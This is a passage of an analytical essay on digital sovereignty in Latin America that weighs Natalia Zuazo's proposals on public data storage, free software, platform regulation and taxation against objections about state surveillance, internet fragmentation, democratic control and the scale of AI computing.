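The same issue arose in 2026, when the regulator ENACOM accepted a conditional donation of satellite internet equipment and service from Elon Musk's company Starlink, with a stated value of $9.978 million. Deputies have asked the government whether anyone sought a quotation from ARSAT. A donated service costs little at first, while Zuazo concedes that public provision is most expensive at the start. Officials with a yearly budget will tend to take the donation unless a rule requires them to compare costs over a longer period.

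### School laptops

Conectar Igualdad shows how quickly a state can lose a capacity it has built. The programme began in 2010 and had given pupils and teachers about five million laptops by 2015. The laptops could run either Microsoft Windows or Huayra, a free operating system that Argentine developers had made for the programme, so it had already put into practice on a large scale what Zuazo proposed about free software in 2018.

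Macri's government took the programme away from the social security agency and in 2018 replaced it with a smaller one. Fernández revived the name in 2022, and spending collapsed again in 2024. School laptops last perhaps five years, so a pause of that length leaves hardly anything to revive, whereas fibre-optic cable lasts for decades and most of a network survives four years of neglect. The laptops' short life supports Zuazo's complaint about the printed booklets of 2020.

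### Free software and the example of Barcelona

ARSAT's engineers have gone further than Zuazo's proposal required. They run the company's cloud on Apache CloudStack, free software whose code they can inspect and change, and McGovern argues for replacing Oracle's databases with a free equivalent. Free hardware is harder, because Latin America makes none of the processors or memory that a data centre needs, and McGovern estimates that a leading chip factory would cost $60 billion. He would settle for a factory that makes simpler chips, like those in washing machines, for under $1 billion.

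Zuazo told Tripodi in July 2018 that Barcelona's policies had been working for about five years, which would date them to 2013. Xavier Trias was mayor then, and his "smart city" programme relied on companies such as Cisco. Ada Colau, who made technological sovereignty a city policy, took office in June 2015, and her government presented its digital plan for 2017–2020 in October 2016. The policy was therefore at most about three years old when Zuazo praised it, although the city had started some of its free software projects under Trias.

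Zuazo was right about the contractors. Francesca Bria, Colau's head of technology, put data ownership clauses into city contracts, and said in 2018 that Vodafone had to give the city machine-readable data every month. Such clauses address the problem Burch and León describe, in which a city cannot leave its supplier without losing years of records. They also give the authorities more data about residents, which Zuazo accepted on the understanding that the state would take charge of their privacy.

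Zuazo also said that companies in Barcelona could not cut off the telephone or wifi of people who had trouble paying. A 2015 Catalan law protects poor households from having their water, gas or electricity cut off, but it does not cover telephone or internet services. Argentina came closer to the policy she described. In the first months of the pandemic it banned disconnection for non-payment, and in August 2020 Fernández declared internet and telephone services essential public services and froze their prices. The companies went to court and the measure failed. Califano also blames its sudden announcement, its vague wording and poor coordination within the state.

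Decidim, a free-software platform on which residents propose and debate city policy, is the part of Barcelona's programme that has most clearly lasted. The city launched it in 2016 and kept it after Colau lost office in 2023, and governments elsewhere have adopted it. Free software has an advantage here over a contract clause, because other cities can maintain Decidim even if Barcelona stops, while a clause protects nobody once a new administration stops enforcing it.

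### Rules, taxes and culture

Zuazo's remaining proposals concern the platforms. She told Linares and colleagues that she had contributed to a document by Observacom, a Latin American observatory of media regulation, on how to regulate large platforms democratically. She objected that platforms write the rules on content, appoint the people who apply them, and present themselves as social networks or news media, whichever suits them. She wanted co-regulation, in which the state, universities and civil society organisations take part alongside the platforms, and thought each country should design its own because media laws differ.

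The European Union has since built something similar with its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The largest platforms must assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In Brazil, a bill to regulate platforms stalled in 2023 after the companies campaigned against it. In June 2025, the country's Supreme Court made platforms liable for more of what their users post. The ruling limits self-regulation but gives universities and civil society no standing role. Argentina has no comparable law.

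In 2020, Zuazo asked only that platforms follow the same tax rules as any other company. She thought Facebook paid more tax in Argentina than Google did, and that delivery services and Uber were less regulated than either. Argentina has charged value added tax on foreign digital services since 2018, but that tax falls mainly on subscribers and does not apply to the companies' profits. Colombia went further in 2024 and began taxing foreign companies on their digital sales to Colombians, even if the companies have no office there.

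She was more forgiving of Netflix. Books, art and film have always needed subsidies, she said, and a country that complains about Netflix should also look at what cultural policy it has developed. Argentina developed an alternative when ARSAT built Cine.Ar Play, which works with the national film institute to stream Argentine films for free. But a country that produces its own work still has to find an audience for it. *El Marginal*, a prison drama that began as a public project, later went to Netflix, a move that Fernández and colleagues present as the privatisation of public content. Netflix brought the series a far larger audience than a state platform could have, but it also took control of how viewers would see it.

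## Objections to sovereignty as the answer, and the replies to them

Most critics of digital sovereignty write about the idea in general, not about Zuazo. Some have in mind Russia or China, whose governments want far more control over the internet than she has ever asked for. Their objections are still relevant to her argument, because a state that owns servers and writes rules for platforms can misuse both and waste a lot of money. Zuazo has answered the worry about surveillance herself, but replies to the other objections have to be inferred from what she has said on related subjects.

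### Surveillance by the state

A foreign company can exploit or lose a person's data, but it cannot arrest anyone. Moving the data into public hands makes it easier for the police to obtain, and Buenos Aires illustrates the risk.

In April 2019 the Buenos Aires city government began using a facial recognition system that compared faces on its cameras with a national list of fugitives. According to *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), by the civil rights group ADC, the city's rules allowed it to use the system only to search for wanted people and to carry out tasks that prosecutors and courts requested. That year police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024). He spent six days in custody. Someone had entered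 his identity number in the list instead of that of another man with the same name. The system had matched him correctly to the list, so better cameras would not have prevented his detention.

Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended Buenos Aires' facial recognition system in April 2022. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that the system had given access to the biometric data of millions of people whom nobody was looking for, including politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists. The list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. A second judge later ruled the system unconstitutional, partly because nobody had studied its effect on privacy. In February 2024 a court kept the suspension in place because the city and the civil society groups suing it could not agree on an audit, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial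 facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

This case is awkward for the view that foreign companies are the main danger. An Argentine firm, Danaide, supplied the system, and the biometric data came from the state's own identity register. Officials went far beyond what the rules allowed even though the data were in Argentina and under Argentine law.

In a June 2020 interview published by Tricontinental, Zuazo had criticised the city's cameras, though her main complaint was that few people objected to them. She also said that any decision to monitor citizens for health reasons should be based on human rights, and that it would be hard to strike a balance. She said she would rather leave such decisions to a state in which many people take part than to a private company. Her answer depends heavily on that participation, and she did not say what should happen when a state lacks it.

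Argentina's national government has since moved away from her condition. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes how the government widened its surveillance powers between December 2023 and December 2025, mainly through decrees and resolutions that Congress never debated. The Ministry of Security spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025. It bought drones and a licence for Clearview AI, an American facial recognition service, and set up an artificial intelligence unit without any specific outside oversight. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and found that some now avoid demonstrations or say less online. Many of the interviewees had particular reason to feel watched, so the interviews are good evidence that this happens but can't show how common it is.

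But the same purchases weaken the case against sovereignty, because they show that a state can watch its citizens with technology it buys from others. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, lists skilful selling by surveillance companies, many of them foreign, among the reasons local governments in the region adopted facial recognition. Keeping ministries' files with Amazon would not have prevented that. A large public database does make abuse easier, though, which is a reason to put strong controls on it before it grows.

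The answer depends on whether courts and auditors can stop a state that holds the data. A court in Buenos Aires did, but only after three years, and Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, reports that similar systems have been spreading to several provinces despite the suspension. An auditor with access to the register's query log could have seen within weeks that the city was looking up far more people than were on the list. Zuazo pointed out in 2020 that Brazil had taken steps to protect personal data under a government she considered not very democratic. If she is right, a country can adopt such safeguards before it has a more democratic government.

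### National rules and a single internet

The internet works because the operators of tens of thousands of separate networks agree to use a common system of names and addresses and voluntarily carry one another's traffic. If each country imposes its own rules on that system, the internet may split into national networks that connect badly.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, examined 34 policies that governments in Asia-Pacific, Africa and Europe had justified by appeal to digital sovereignty. None of the policies came from Latin America. Its *Explorando la Soberanía Digital y su Impacto en Internet* (2022) finds that the harm a policy does depends on its purpose and whom it empowers.

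Policies that increase state control for national security did the most damage. Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires carriers to install traffic-filtering equipment. It also provides for state-controlled resolvers, the computers that turn a website's name into its numerical address. A government that controls the resolvers can send people in the country to a different site from the one people reach elsewhere, or to none. India told network operators to set their clocks by government servers. Encryption relies on accurate time, so a fault in those servers could disrupt services across the country.

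Policies meant to strengthen the local economy did little harm and sometimes helped. The African Union, for example, wants more exchange points, where networks can swap local traffic directly. India's preference for Indian hardware in data centres could rule out cheaper or more suitable equipment, but that would mainly hurt India. The Internet Society takes no position on sovereignty itself. It judged each policy by its declared aims, which probably makes some governments look better than they should.

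Zuazo has not replied to this objection, but nearly everything she proposes belongs with the economic policies. If the ministry in Buenos Aires moves its files from Virginia to ARSAT, internet names and routes stay the same for everyone else. Free software and taxes on platforms don't change them either. A law requiring every company to keep its users' data in Argentina would be different, but Zuazo's storage proposal covered only public bodies. Brazil considered a similar law after the Snowden revelations, but Dilma Rousseff's government dropped the idea in 2014 to get its internet bill through Congress.

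Her wish for each country to design its own co-regulation is more open to objection. Google can afford lawyers in twenty countries, while a small Uruguayan company that wants to sell across the region may not be able to afford them in three. A country may also resort to technical measures to enforce its legal rules when a platform ignores them. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered carriers to block the social network X, which had defied its orders and had no legal representative in the country. The block lasted more than five weeks, until the company complied. It may have been justified, but a national authority still cut users off from a global service.

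The Internet Society recommends that governments assess a policy's effect on the internet before they adopt it. For Zuazo's proposals, this assessment could be quite short, because governments would only have to establish whether a measure makes anyone outside the state change how they route traffic, look up names or encrypt messages. Public storage would pass, but whether co-regulation passes would depend on the penalties.

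### Whose sovereignty

The word "sovereignty" is so vague that people who want opposite things can use it. Xi Jinping has used it to defend each state's right to regulate the internet as it likes. In 2022 a group of Brazilian citizens used it to ask for open technology and shared data centres. Citizens therefore learn very little about what a government will do when it announces a policy of digital sovereignty. Sovereignty may also put control with the wrong party, since a state can gain control of a technology without its people gaining any.

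In *Soberanía digital*, Suárez-Gonzalo (2023) identifies three political obstacles to digital sovereignty. One is "data domination", in which big companies have so much power that citizens depend on their goodwill to exercise basic rights, and public institutions struggle to control the companies. Zuazo would agree with nearly all of this.

Another problem is technocracy, in which officials let data processing guide or replace political decisions. In its extreme form, which the researcher César Hidalgo has proposed, software agents would replace elected representatives. Suárez-Gonzalo also gives a more ordinary example from Spain, where a government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills turned down people who were entitled to it. The authorities refused to show the code to Civio, a Spanish organisation, until the Supreme Court ordered them to disclose it in 2025, after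 years of litigation. The state already had full control of the program, so more technological sovereignty for the state would not have helped the people who were turned down. They were in much the same position as Sarah Wysocki, the teacher in Washington who could not find out how her score worked.

The remaining problem is technosolutionism, Morozov's name for the belief that the right technology can solve any problem. It is close to what Zuazo calls techno-optimism, but Suárez-Gonzalo also finds it among people who build technology for democracy. Online platforms are good at collecting votes from large numbers of people but less good at getting them to reason together, and some run on the big companies' servers. Suárez-Gonzalo still supports digital sovereignty, but she wants it to extend popular sovereignty, so that citizens help decide who designs technology, for whom and for what purpose.

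Some groups in Latin America already try to work this way. *Construyendo soberanía digital en América Latina* (Guerra-González, Suárez-Estrada and Ceratto-Pargman, 2022) is based on interviews with founders of four collectives, three in Mexico and one in Argentina, between 2019 and 2021. Sursiendo, in Chiapas, equates sovereignty with the autonomy of communities, and finds presidents' talk of national technology rather empty because the internet crosses borders. The Laboratorio de Interconectividades teaches women to defend themselves online and considers free software worthless without feminism. El Rule, in Mexico City, holds public conversations about technology. One of its members argued that when a politician decides for a community, the community's people lose the chance to be responsible for themselves.

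The Argentine collective Atalaya Sur disagrees with Sursiendo about the state. It has built a community network in Villa 20, a poor neighbourhood of Buenos Aires with more than 30,000 residents. Its founders say companies have no interest in serving some areas, even when people there can pay, and that the same was true of water and electricity until the state stepped in. They consider digital sovereignty impossible without a strong state to regulate the companies. Atalaya Sur had to connect thousands of homes, and of the collectives studied it most wanted the state's help. The researchers chose collectives that had lasted, on average, more than five years, so the study offers little evidence about why others fail.

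Zuazo often talks about "politicising technology", which avoids some of this problem because it is a call for public argument that doesn't specify who should be sovereign. Her proposal for co-regulation would also give civil society a formal role. Her plan for public storage is weaker on this point, because citizens' only part in it is as the people whose data are stored. She could fix this without changing the rest of the plan, for instance by adding a requirement that ministries publish their contracts and the code of any program that decides who gets a benefit.

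Comparing a public service with a private one could test the objection by showing whether the public service's users can more easily get an explanation, correct a mistake or change a rule. Another test would be to count how many community networks survive without public money. ARSAT already sells capacity to cooperatives, so the state and communities can sometimes divide the work.

### Scale and artificial intelligence

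Even a well-governed state may be too small to train its own leading AI models. Storing case files takes a few rooms of servers, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and a country that falls behind has to keep spending to catch up. In *Respuestas políticas frente a la interdependencia digital*, Pomares (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that tried to use Chinese chips in 2025 but went back to chips from Nvidia, a US company, for training. If a leading Chinese developer needed a foreign supplier, Argentina would too.

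The region's projects vary enormously in size:

| Project | Who runs it | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian AI plan, 2024–2028 | Federal government | 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) | Aims for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers |
| Latam-GPT, released in February 2026 | CENIA, a Chilean research centre, with partners across the region | About $550,000 for the first version | Amazon's cloud, with a university supercomputer in Chile to follow |
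| Data centre in Canelones, Uruguay | Google | More than $850 million | Not public |
| Stargate Argentina, proposed in October 2025 | OpenAI and Sur Energy | Up to $25 billion | Up to 500 megawatts |

Foreign companies lead the two largest building projects. Brazil's plan is the only public one of comparable size, and most of its money is meant for business innovation. It averages about $800 million a year, about 1% of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. Uruguay's national supercomputing centre started in 2018 with about thirty graphics processors, while Meta used up to 16,000 much faster ones to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models.

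Latam-GPT's $550,000 budget was enough to adapt an existing model, but not to train a comparable one from scratch. Meta reported using 7 million processor-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, while Latam-GPT's budget would buy 275,000 hours, about 4 per cent as many. CENIA therefore took Meta's finished model and trained it further on Latin American texts. The result depends on an American company's decision to publish its work, and Meta may not publish its next model.

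But using a model is much cheaper than training one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. ARSAT could run it for a ministry on a single server, and Meta could not switch it off. This is close to the free software Zuazo asked for in 2018. She never suggested that Argentina should train a leading model, so the objection from scale applies to a more ambitious proposal than hers.

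Microsoft argues that a country can have AI sovereignty without going it alone, by keeping control of what matters most to it and relying on partners for the rest. Much of this is true, since no country in the region could build the whole chain from chips to applications. But Microsoft has an obvious interest in the argument, because it sells the cloud services and models that such a country would buy, and in 2024 it promised to invest 14.7 billion reais in Brazil. A partnership with Microsoft also has legal limits. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, although he said this had not happened.

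Countries can also work with their neighbours rather than alone, as Latam-GPT's partners do. LACIGF's *Geopolítica de la infraestructura digital*, a report on a session of the region's internet governance forum, calls for technical coordination and more public infrastructure like Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. Most Brazilian adults now use Pix, which shows that a Latin American state can run a very large platform. But Brazil is a much larger market than Argentina, and its central bank could oblige the big banks to join.

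Larger countries also do not always score higher on AI. In a regional index for 2025, reproduced in the IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*, Uruguay scores 62.3 and Argentina 53.0, although Argentina has about thirteen times as many people. Chile leads with 70.6, ahead of Brazil with 67.4. But the index measures infrastructure, skills and institutions, and a country can do well on those while renting most of its computing power abroad.

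The objection is strongest for training leading models and weakest for storage, payments and the use of models that anyone can download. To decide whether it holds for a particular service, a government would need to know what its own version would cost and what it would lose if the foreign supplier withdrew. That loss may be growing. Pomares also cites a June 2026 directive by Donald Trump on priority access to the most advanced models.

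### Why the idea has had little effect on policy

Latin American governments demanded sovereignty over information long before Zuazo wrote about it. In the 1970s, several tried to limit the influence of American news and television, and joined other poorer countries in calling for a new world information order. Becerra and Waisbord (2024), in *Soberanía y nacionalismo en entornos digitales*, ask why nothing similar happened with the internet. Left-wing governments in the 2000s and 2010s fought big national media groups over who owned television channels, but they largely accepted American platforms, as did the conservatives who followed them.

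Becerra and Waisbord give three reasons. The region's digital economies are small, and the region accounts for less than 1 per cent of the market value of the world's seventy largest platforms. No government, except perhaps Brazil's, has hoped to make its country a world power. And there has been no "digital developmentalism", meaning a lasting alliance between the state and national business to build an industry.

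The least convincing objection is that some countries are too small for such policies. Rwanda, whose economy is much smaller than Argentina's, claimed ownership of all data generated on its territory in 2017. In 2021, Senegal's president ordered the state's data moved to a national data centre that the Chinese government had paid for. Small countries can evidently adopt these policies, though they may need outside funding to carry them out.

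The missing alliance explains more. MercadoLibre, the region's most successful technology company, runs largely on American cloud services, so it has little reason to campaign for public ones. Without support from business, a programme depends on whichever government is in office, and Argentina's school laptops and ARSAT's data centre both suffered when governments changed. Becerra and Waisbord go slightly too far in saying there has been no digital developmentalism, since the laptops and the data centre were both attempts at it. Their article also came out before most of the AI projects in the table.

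The debate has grown since then. UNDP (2026) treats the region's low computing capacity and the processing of its data elsewhere as a sovereignty problem. Latin American organisations took a joint position to the United Nations dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. In Globethics (2026), they describe their region as historically peripheral in the forums that set the rules of the digital economy.

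Pressure from the United States may be a further reason for caution. Becerra and Waisbord mention it when discussing 5G mobile networks but do not include it among their three causes. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its support for government-developed electronic payments, which in practice means Pix. Argentina's promise to recognise American data protection came four months later, as part of a trade framework. A government adopting Zuazo's proposals now would have to consider possible tariffs, which she had no reason to do in 2018.
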